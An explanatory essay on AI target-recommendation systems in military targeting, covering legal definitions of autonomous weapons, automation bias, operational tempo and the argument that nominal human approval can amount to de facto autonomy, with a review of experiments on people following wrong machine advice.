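# Automation bias, operational tempo and de facto autonomy in AI target-recommendation systems

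## What is a target-recommendation system, and what does the human approve?

A target-recommendation system is software that proposes people or objects to attack and leaves the decision to strike to a person. Armed forces adopt these systems largely because drones, satellites and intercepted communications produce more data than their analysts can review. The software searches the data and picks out what resembles a target, and an officer accepts or rejects each recommendation.

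A target-recommendation system is one kind of decision-support system, a wider class of programs that assist human decision-makers. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe three tasks these programs can perform. They can indicate relevant information, for instance by filtering or flagging it, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend actions, which includes nominating targets. A program may do one or all of these. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a computer-vision system that draws its operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. A target-recommendation system goes further because its output is a proposal to attack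 something.

An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention once activated. Lawyers and diplomats generally distinguish between the two kinds of system, and this matters because the main international talks, held in Geneva, concern autonomous weapons. The dispute over target-recommendation systems is about whether the distinction still holds when the person who approves a strike has little time or little information to check the machine's proposal.

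### The targeting cycle

Military doctrines describe the path from a war aim to a strike and back as a cycle. Models of this cycle vary between armed forces. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published ones into four phases: goals, target identification, mission execution and assessment.

In the goals phase, commanders decide what the targeting effort is meant to achieve. Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that AI support for these high-level decisions was probably more an aspiration than a fact, though wargaming software may influence them indirectly.

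Recommendation software is used mostly in target identification, when staff look for candidates, build target lists and choose the means of attack. Software can nominate a person as a possible target if data on their daily movements and habits (their "pattern of life") resemble data on people whom the force already suspects. It can also rank the list. Some programs advise on how to carry out the attack, and one US start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps users choose a munition for a given target. Others might improve the estimate of civilian harm, for example by mapping critical infrastructure nearby. Officers then decide which candidates stay on the list.

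During mission execution, forces find the target and attack it. Decision-support software can keep the target's location up to date or alert operators when a listed person's phone is detected at a particular place, as one Israeli system reportedly does. Autonomous weapon systems operate only in this phase. In the assessment phase that follows, software can help estimate the damage.

The phases overlap, so there is often no single moment at which "the human approves the target". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) similarly describes selection in NATO doctrine as a process in which staff apply successive criteria to narrow a pool of candidates, until someone formally approves a few for attack. NATO's deliberate targeting process has six phases and produces a plan for attacking targets the force already knows exist. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up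 too late for such planning, and leaves less room for repeated vetting.

### One recommendation, from sensor to strike

The invented example below shows what the approver sees. Its details are schematic because armed forces seldom publish the screens their officers use, and layouts surely differ.

A drone films a row of vehicles under trees at the edge of a village. A vision model trained on many labelled pictures draws a box around one vehicle in the video and labels it "rocket launcher", with a confidence score of 0.87. Another program compares the vehicle's position with older satellite images and a radio signal intercepted nearby the day before. The match moves the vehicle up a queue of possible targets. An analyst glances at the entry and passes it on, and the software adds a suggested munition and an estimate of civilian harm.

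The approving officer now has a location on a map or image, a label and the score. Sometimes the officer can also open the sources, such as the video clip, the satellite picture or the record of the intercept. The officer can approve, reject or ask for more information. If the officer approves, the system records the decision and a crew fires. The recorded decision is the formal approval, meaning an authorised person's acceptance of a recommended target, regardless of how much checking came before it.

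The confidence score, which is easy to misread, measures how strongly the image matches a category that the model learned in training. A score of 0.87 means an 87% chance of a real launcher only if the developers have tested the model in similar conditions and found that about 87% of the objects it scored at 0.87 were launchers. The score also doesn't measure who is in nearby buildings.

The officer must do more than agree with a label, because under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it must take every feasible step to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari breaks this duty into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and singling out the particular person or object. In the invented case, the software has done nearly all of the gathering and has singled out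 the vehicle. Its label is relevant to the target's legal characterisation but does not settle it. The officer must still assess how reliable the information is, which is hard to do from a label and a number alone, so access to the sources matters. The officer must also judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Sari notes that this judgement can only follow verification, because the rule on proportionality applies to attacks on military objectives.

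Much of the process also never reaches the officer for approval. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a program that ranks targets influences which ones its users see and focus on. Developers may also have chosen the general types of target long before anyone deployed the software. If the model wrongly labels an ambulance as a launcher, the ambulance at least appears on the screen, where somebody may catch the mistake, but a family that the model fails to detect beside a real launcher won't appear there at all.

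Writers on military AI usually describe the approver's role by its position relative to a decision "loop". Bode (2025) distinguishes three positions in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. People in the loop must authorise the release of force, whether they consider a specific target beforehand or choose from a list. People on the loop supervise a system that can detect targets and fire on them by itself, and may have only a veto that expires after a set time. Off the loop, the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets with no human involvement or oversight. Target-recommendation systems nominally keep a person in the loop.

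### How the definitions describe the missing human

No single definition of an autonomous weapon system binds everyone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats this lack of agreement as a reason for the United States to update its own definition. The wordings that matter most here come from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

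The American definition is in the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* sets out its own definition. The expert group, the GGE on LAWS, worked for years on a draft that its chair kept revising, and its *Rolling text* (2025) gives the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025. The wording had changed by the time the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and Sari's post quotes the new version.

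| Definition | What the weapon does | Words for the absent human |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | selects and engages, once activated | "without further intervention by an operator" |
| ICRC | selects and engages | "without human intervention" |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | identifies, selects and engages | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" |
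| Expert group's draft, June 2026 | identifies, selects and engages | "without intervention by a human operating the system" |
| Expert group's final report, September 2026 | is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, with loss of life | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

Under all of these wordings, switching the weapon on does not count as intervention. The American text refers to *further* intervention, after activation. The ICRC explains that once a person has activated the weapon, sensor readings trigger the use of force when they fit a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The December text adds that a system can still fit the description even if a human operator set the parameters of the target. Intervention would therefore have to be something a person does about a particular target after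 activation. None of the wordings specifies how much the person has to do, so they leave open whether a purely nominal approval counts.

Between December and June the expert group dropped the phrase "in the execution of these tasks", which had tied the human's absence to identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The newer, looser wording refers only to a person operating the system. By September "can" had become "is capable of". Before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered and declined proposals in those terms. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that the attacking personnel have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified, from a category within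 which the system picks the objects to hit. The characterisation still covers a system that picks objects in this way.

The final text sets out elements for a possible instrument and is not a treaty. Turkey stated for the record that it understands the characterisation to be descriptive and the elements to create no new legal obligations.

### Why a system that waits for approval normally falls outside

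A target-recommendation system may identify a target, and on a generous reading may even select one, but it does not engage the target, which is the last function in every row of the table. A person has to approve its output before a strike, and on an ordinary reading that approval is an intervention. Sari adds that decision-support software is not a weapon because it does not itself apply force, whereas an autonomous weapon system is a weapon and comes under the rules on weapons. The ICRC likewise leaves decision-support systems out of its position paper, but ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, a page on military AI, lists them beside autonomous weapons as a separate source of significant risk, partly because people may rely too heavily on their outputs.

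American policy also has a category for the weapon that attacks the target. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups "that have been selected by an operator". A missile that steers itself to a vehicle fits this definition if an officer chose the vehicle, even if software suggested it.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system harms no one until a person believes the output and acts on it. The case for treating the two differently therefore depends entirely on that person's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the system's recommendation.

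Some equipment can operate on either side of the line. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's classification can depend as much on its configuration and rules of engagement as on its hardware. The expert group's emphasis on capability seems to lead to a different conclusion, since it would include a weapon with an automatic mode even while its crew operates it manually. Neither approach covers recommendation software with no connection to a weapon. It is harder to classify software in a network that could pass targets straight to a launcher if a commander switched off the approval step. EJIL: Talk! warns that, on a literal reading, individual parts of a network of sensors and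 processors may fall within the new wording simply because they can contribute to targeting. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn would prefer lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous.

### Automation bias, operational tempo and de facto autonomy

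Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. People show it when they follow wrong advice, and also when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it. Under the December 2025 rolling text, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias as far as possible, but this is one of the measures for lethal autonomous weapon systems. It doesn't cover an officer approving recommendations from software that falls outside the definition of those systems, although that officer is the person most obviously exposed to the bias.

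Operational tempo is the rate at which a force finds, approves and strikes targets. Review time is the time a person spends checking one recommendation before approving or rejecting it. If recommendations arrive faster and the number of reviewers stays the same, review time falls. Oliverio (2026) reported that concern from a hearing in Washington in September 2026, in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

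De facto autonomy means that a person formally approves every strike, and the record shows that approval, but the machine's output in effect determines whether the strike goes ahead. Bode calls the human in this arrangement "ornamental".

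## Why might a strike that a person approved still be autonomous in effect?

De facto autonomy is a conclusion, and several claims about people and machines have to hold before it follows. The argument runs:

1. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to question it.
2. The software produces more recommendations than the available staff can check.
3. Time pressure makes people defer more and check less.
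4. The approval therefore no longer affects which targets the force strikes.
5. The system therefore does what an autonomous weapon does, although a person approved every strike.

Experiments and wartime records can support or undermine the first three steps. Step 4 is harder to establish from this evidence, because people can defer too often and still catch a good share of the mistakes. Step 5 depends partly on how one defines autonomy, so a reader could accept the first four steps without accepting the fifth.

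Bo and Dorsey (2024) write in *The 'Need' for Speed* that the speed and scale of target production, together with the complexity of the data processing, "may make human judgment impossible or, de facto, meaningless", even when the software sends each recommendation to a human decision-maker. They say that the implications of such software are in some cases comparable to those of weapons, but they don't call it an autonomous weapon. They advise against extending the Geneva expert group's remit to cover it, since that might undo progress already made.

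### Where the argument came from

The argument began in engineering, where Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor, wrote in 2004 about automation bias in decision aids for urgent tasks. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, then addressed responsibility. One of her cases was the Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Cummings proposed that an interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from their actions. They may feel that the machine is in charge even if they don't believe it is right.

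Her remedies mostly concerned design. She recommended keeping operators engaged and involving as few people as possible in each decision, so that responsibility would not be spread too thinly. She did not become a campaigner. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she complained of emotional rhetoric in the debate, and the subtitle presented "meaningful human certification" as a possible alternative to meaningful human control.

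Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016) applied research on supervisory control, people's oversight of automated machinery, to weapons. He summarised the argument for an audience of diplomats in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He explained that people reason in two ways. Fast, automatic reasoning readily accepts suggestions, fills gaps with a coherent story and overlooks missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until the observer looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. Slower, deliberative reasoning can correct the first impression, but it needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Sharkey therefore judged it unacceptable for a program to select a target and a person merely to approve it. Apart from an experiment by Cummings on supervising missiles in flight, his evidence is largely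 a general account of human reasoning, much of it from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. This evidence makes step 1 plausible for targeting staff, but it does not measure how they behave.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz builds on Sharkey's summary. She disputes governments' usual view that technology is a neutral tool whose user stays in charge, and she does so even for systems that only suggest a target to an operator. In her account, the operator is one element of a larger system and is limited by a habit of deferring to computers, too little knowledge of how the software reached its output, and too little time. She doubts that people can keep morally adequate control under these conditions, though she still sees value in meaningful human control as a legal concept.

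Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, looked for the same problem in weapons already in service. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied human–machine interaction in four that had shot down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. As designers automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, in roles the study calls "minimal but impossibly complex". It describes human control as "meaningless" both because operators cannot deliberate at the speed and complexity of the system and because what people accept as human control has come to mean less over the years. However, air defence crews may have seconds before a missile arrives, whereas staff reviewing a parked vehicle can often take longer if their command allows it.

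Lawyers then brought the argument to recommendation software. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) explains that the debate had left such software out because people often presume that human oversight will correct its errors, and so think them non-critical. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use reported Israeli practice to argue that the software can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Bode has meanwhile come to describe agency as distributed between humans and machines along a spectrum. This view is in tension with step 4, which treats the approval as having no effect at all.

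### Four versions of the argument

Writers who reach step 4 get there by different routes. The earlier invented example of an officer looking at a vehicle that the software has labelled "rocket launcher" can illustrate each route.

In the psychological version, the officer trusts the software too much. Suppose an officer has half an hour to review a single recommendation and can open the drone video with one click, but approves the strike without watching it because the software is usually right. Cummings and Sharkey both describe this tendency. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Automation Bias* (2024), Gökhan Güneysu argues that a supervisor who accepts automated solutions without ever questioning them leaves no real human control. He writes about autonomous weapons under human supervision, and would prefer comprehensive restraint or a ban, but his reasoning applies equally well to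 an officer approving recommendations on a screen.

A strike can be autonomous in effect even when the officer approving it distrusts the system, because there may be too little time to check its recommendations. An officer who doubts every label may still have 300 of them to review in the last hour of a shift. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, states that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. Whether they can depends on how many people a force assigns to the job as well as on human limits. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also objects to the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks, and adds that a party which deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions.

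Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, made the informational version of this argument in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* in April 2026. She argues that when software turns scattered data into a target profile ready for engagement, the officer sees a conclusion without the context that gave the data meaning. In her example, a civilian who takes part in hostilities loses legal protection only while taking part. The officer therefore needs to know what the person is doing now, which a profile built from past correlations may not show. More time or scepticism would not help the officer. Villar does not object to software that only displays what sensors have gathered, because the user can still work out from the display who or what is a lawful target. Her argument is therefore weaker where the officer can open the underlying sources and understand them.

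Even open sources may not be enough if nobody knows what the software responded to. Schwarz recalls a neural network that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to tell snow from grass. A reviewer who saw only the label "wolf" would have had no reason to suspect this.

The organisational version places the cause in the chain of command. The officer has the time, the video and a serious doubt, but superiors count approvals, or require a written explanation for every rejection and none for an approval. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that judgement risks becoming procedural when commanders associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. Bo and Dorsey quote an Israeli official who told +972 Magazine, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The official was describing target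 production, and an approver might work under different incentives. Dorsey describes a subtler pressure from the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of civilian deaths that commanders decide in advance they will accept. An officer can come to treat the legal question of whether the harm is excessive as a comparison of two figures.

These versions often occur together. Bo and Dorsey argue that speed worsens automation bias, and that the volume of recommendations encourages people to act when waiting would be better. But any one version could hold alone, which matters because the numbered argument relies only on deference, volume and time. If experiments showed that officers do not over-trust software, step 1 would fail, but step 4 might still be true because the officers see too little or because their superiors penalise refusals.

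Officers can also trust a system too little. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* lists this problem, algorithm aversion, beside automation bias, and treats doctrine and rules of engagement as a further influence. An officer who distrusts the system and rejects sound recommendations still has a large effect on which targets the force strikes, though a bad one. Step 4 concerns only whether approval has an effect, which is a lower standard than judging well.

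### What a high approval rate shows

If a force approves nine recommendations in ten, critics may take this as evidence of deference, while the force may take it as evidence that the software is accurate. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. One checks them carefully. The other rejects 9% of them without regard to whether they are correct.

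| | Careful officer | Inattentive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations rejected | 10 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 80 | 9 |
| Total approved | 910 | 910 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | 91 |

A careful officer and an inattentive one can both approve 91% of a system's recommendations. The difference shows only when someone separates the correct recommendations from the wrong ones. The careful officer approves about 99% of the correct recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, while the inattentive officer approves 91% of each. Approval is useful to the extent that an officer approves correct recommendations at a higher rate than wrong ones.

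With better software, even this evidence becomes scarce. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, the careful officer might approve 999, and the record would look almost the same as that of an officer who approves everything. Yet the careful officer would have stopped other mistakes if there had been any. Step 4 is therefore best read as the claim that the officer would have approved the recommendation even if it had been wrong. Counting how often officers overrule the machine does not establish that.

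A strike can also be wrong when the target is correctly identified. Even if software identified launchers perfectly, the officer would still have to judge whether a strike would cause excessive harm, and a high approval rate might conceal that the officer was not making that judgement. A good record addresses the worry about mistaken strikes, but it does not show who or what selected the targets, since an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake would still be autonomous.

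A distinction that Blanchard and Bruun draw complicates step 5. They say an autonomous weapon turns a general decision that people made in advance into particular targets during the attack, whereas recommendation software shows a person each target first. The difference nearly disappears in one case, when a commander orders staff to accept every recommendation above a certain confidence score, because the commander has then made a general decision in advance and the software picks the particular targets. The organisational version is therefore the closest match to an autonomous weapon, even though it depends least on anyone trusting the machine. The capacity version matches less consistently, because a force that properly checks one recommendation in ten is making human decisions about some strikes and not others.

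### Is the power to refuse enough?

The opposing view is that a person who can refuse, and who must answer for the result, has made the decision, however quickly. Blanchard and Bruun come close to this view when they write that the user of decision-support software "makes the particular targeting decision", although they also warn that the user may become a passive approver. Nadibaidze quotes Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that runs the Maven targeting system, calling it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

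There are reasons beyond official reassurance to think that a person who approves a strike has decided on it. Speed alone doesn't rule out a decision, since a soldier who fires after a second's thought in an ambush has still chosen to fire. Relying on others doesn't rule it out either, since commanders routinely approve human analysts' work without rereading every source. Software might even improve decisions. Blanchard and Bruun note that it can relieve people of sifting data by hand and leave them room for higher-order thinking. An officer who approves a strike without looking has arguably been negligent, a fault only a decision-maker can commit, and saying that the machine made the decision would give that officer an excuse.

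Answerability may also reduce automation bias. Cummings reports a flight-simulation study in which people who had to justify their performance showed less of it. A rule that treats the approver as the decision-maker could therefore help ensure that the approver actually makes the decision instead of deferring to the system.

A related defence relies on other people's checks more than on the approver's power to refuse. An article in the legal journal *Justice* says the Israeli military confines its AI systems to early intelligence gathering, and later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. If those reviews work as described, a hurried final approval would matter less, but written procedures cannot prove that they work that way in practice.

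Schwarz answers the simple view with a remark that the mathematician Norbert Wiener made in 1960. Wiener wrote that being able to change the machine's course is not enough if "we lack information on which to base consideration of such an action". She adds an account of responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On her reading, people act as moral agents only if they know enough to foresee the likely outcomes, and if the way they reach the decision is their own, free of duress or undue influence. The power to refuse does not by itself meet either condition. She also resists the comparison with human colleagues. An operator who receives a troubling order can use what they know of the commander's training, preferences and biases to judge whether to object, but has much less information about opaque software.

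The two sides are partly answering different questions. A guard who decides to wave every car through a gate without looking deserves the blame if a bomb gets in, but did not choose which cars entered. Similarly, an officer who approves a strike without checking the recommendation can be fully responsible for it even though the software in effect chose the target. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) similarly argues that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by where the human stands in relation to the loop and instead ask how, and how far, people retain control.

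An officer who had no fair chance to refuse a strike may not be answerable for it. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog warns that leaving the decision to a controlling human may make that person formally but not actually responsible, and that institutions may press soldiers into this position. A commander who allows five seconds for each target, or punishes officers who reject too many, leaves them little real power to refuse and therefore bears much of the responsibility.

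## How often do people follow a wrong machine recommendation?

How often people follow a wrong recommendation depends heavily on the task. In one experiment on identifying aircraft, wrong advice from an algorithm changed the answers of American officer cadets about one time in twelve. In another, people playing drone operators abandoned their own judgement in most of the cases where a robot's advice contradicted it, although the advice was random. The largest experiment with military personnel found that they trusted software less than they trusted human intelligence officers. These findings bear on step 1 of the argument for de facto autonomy, which is that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to question it.

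### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. They took the public group from an earlier survey and, to match the cadets, kept only respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, judging by the wing's taper, the wingtip's shape and the tail's shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft obscured.

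Participants answered first in every round. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and only when the advice was attributed to the algorithm.

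| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with the algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice, as the study counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following, in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are out of all the easier rounds in which people had the algorithm's advice, right or wrong. This makes 3.9% and 9.0% look reassuringly low, because nobody can follow wrong advice when the advice is right. The last row better measures how often people followed wrong advice. It comes from a regression on the 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The uncertainty ranges are fairly wide (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public), but they do not overlap.

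The figures for rejecting correct advice should be read with more caution. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused it nearly nine times in ten. The rate is probably this high because of how responses were coded. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and their totals match the number of all easier rounds with the algorithm's advice, including those where it agreed with the participant. The "rejections" therefore probably include many cadets who kept a correct answer after the algorithm gave the same one. If so, 44% and 45% are not rates of algorithm aversion, and they cannot support the study's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting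 the algorithm.

The same coding probably makes the figures for wrong advice too low. When the algorithm repeated a participant's mistake, the participant had no reason to switch, and the error did not count as automation bias. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice differed from a participant's first answer only when that answer was right. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public 52%. If they did about as well in the timed rounds, cadets abandoned a correct answer roughly 11% of the time when the algorithm contradicted it, and the public roughly 35%.

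A score of 52% on a two-way choice is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so part of what the study labels bias in the public may have been sensible. But skill does not seem to explain the whole gap between the groups, because a gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. Knowledge of AI did not predict errors in the regression after the researchers controlled for which group a person belonged to. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. They were volunteers from a compulsory course that offered a small bonus in marks for taking part, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They had nothing at stake in their answers, and they are future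 second lieutenants, not the experienced staff who review targets.

The study also differed from real targeting in that every participant formed a judgement before seeing any advice. The officer in the earlier invented example starts with the software's label, "rocket launcher", and has no first answer to defend. That may make it easier to follow the machine, so the cadets' low error rate might not carry over to a target-recommendation system.

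### When people cannot check the answer

The public group came from a survey of 9,000 adults reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It mainly measured how often people changed their answers after advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so this measure shows the advice's influence, not how often people followed wrong advice. People with the least background in AI switched to the algorithm's answer in about 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

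The differences are modest, but two other results help to explain when advice has most influence. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. In other words, they relied on advice more when they were less able to see the answer for themselves. (The harder rounds also combined hidden features with time pressure, so they cannot separate the two.)

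In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants almost nothing to check a robot's advice against. Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random and contradicted them half the time.

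In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their answers for an animated humanoid and 65.1% for a plain machine that displayed its answer as text.

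Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants did trust the robot more than its advice warranted. But they had no feedback to show them that the robot was useless, and the task left them unsure of themselves. In the laboratory, those who changed their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who kept theirs. Participants were also less willing to give up a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. The researchers stress that their task does not resemble military procedures for identifying threats, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

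The 67% and the cadets' 8% are not directly comparable, because Holbrook's team counted only disagreements, but even the rough corrected figures of 11% and 35% are well below 67%. Of the many differences between the two tasks, the most relevant to targeting is probably that the cadets could compare the picture with a guide, while the would-be drone operators had only a faint memory. An officer who can open the drone video is roughly in the cadets' position, while one who sees only a label and a confidence score is closer to that of the would-be drone operators, although formal approval would look the same in either case.

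### Errors of omission

People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on a mislabelled ambulance, and an error of omission when they overlook something, such as a family, because the software failed to detect it.

Researchers drew this distinction well before the current military software existed. Much of the early work concerned pilots and cockpit automation. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described how people use automated aids as a "heuristic replacement" for examining information carefully themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick examined whether automation bias affects decision-making in a 1999 paper, and Cummings studied the question for urgent military decisions. Later reviews in medical informatics collected broader evidence on automated advice. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed people in nine countries because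 existing experiments tended to use small American samples and rarely looked at military uses.

The newer experiments have mostly measured errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only if advice had appeared. Their percentages therefore exclude cases in which people miss something because the machine failed to flag it.

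A workflow built for speed can also narrow the options long before a commander is aware of a choice, which an essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls the "triage trap". The essay contrasts this with classic automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, a commander could be properly sceptical of every recommendation on the list and still never consider what the software left off it. Experiments that present one aircraft and one piece of advice do not test for this.

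### Why a more accurate machine can increase deference

Better software produces fewer wrong recommendations, but people may accept a larger share of those that remain. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported a consistent finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

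A plausible reason is that people learn from the results of their checking. A reviewer who examines 200 recommendations and finds nothing wrong has reason to spend less effort on the next one, and has had no practice in recognising mistakes.

Officers can approve a larger share of wrong recommendations and still make fewer mistaken strikes. Suppose, as an invented example, that one system makes 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 and its officers approve 20% of them, resulting in 20 mistaken strikes. A better system makes only 10 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, but its officers have grown used to its being right and approve 90% of them, resulting in 9 mistaken strikes. For someone whose main worry is civilians killed in error, the second arrangement is an improvement. However, its officers stop only one wrong recommendation, so human approval has less effect on the outcome, which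 is the subject of step 4 of the argument.

The advice in both the West Point and the robot experiments was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field a system that inaccurate. If deference does rise with accuracy, those experiments may underestimate how readily people would accept a rare mistake from a system that is nearly always right. How a system is described also seems to matter slightly. In the nine-country survey, people were about two percentage points more likely to switch when the algorithm was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" than when it was described as still in training.

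### Rejecting a machine that is right

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 the machine's classification was wrong, but here people would have been safer had the crew deferred to the system.

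Experiments on algorithm aversion also complicate the claim that people generally defer to machines. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner protecting a patrol and watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger took out either a firearm or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some clips had correct or incorrect text labels imitating those of image-recognition software, and others had no labels.

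The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. In the clear clips with the camera or rifle, for example, they were right 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. In case the pictures had been too easy, the researchers blurred the footage for a second group and again found no significant effect. The object the stranger was holding mattered far more. Many trainees fired at the person carrying the camera, which had an unusual shape.

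Unlike the people with the robot, these trainees could spot the software's mistakes. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first one. That fits the research on accuracy, since people have a reason to rely on themselves when they can see a machine's errors. However, only 27 people took part in the blurred round, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants in that round said that wrong labels had negatively affected their decisions in 45% of cases. Some found the clips slow and felt no urgency, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that people with less time might have relied on the labels more.

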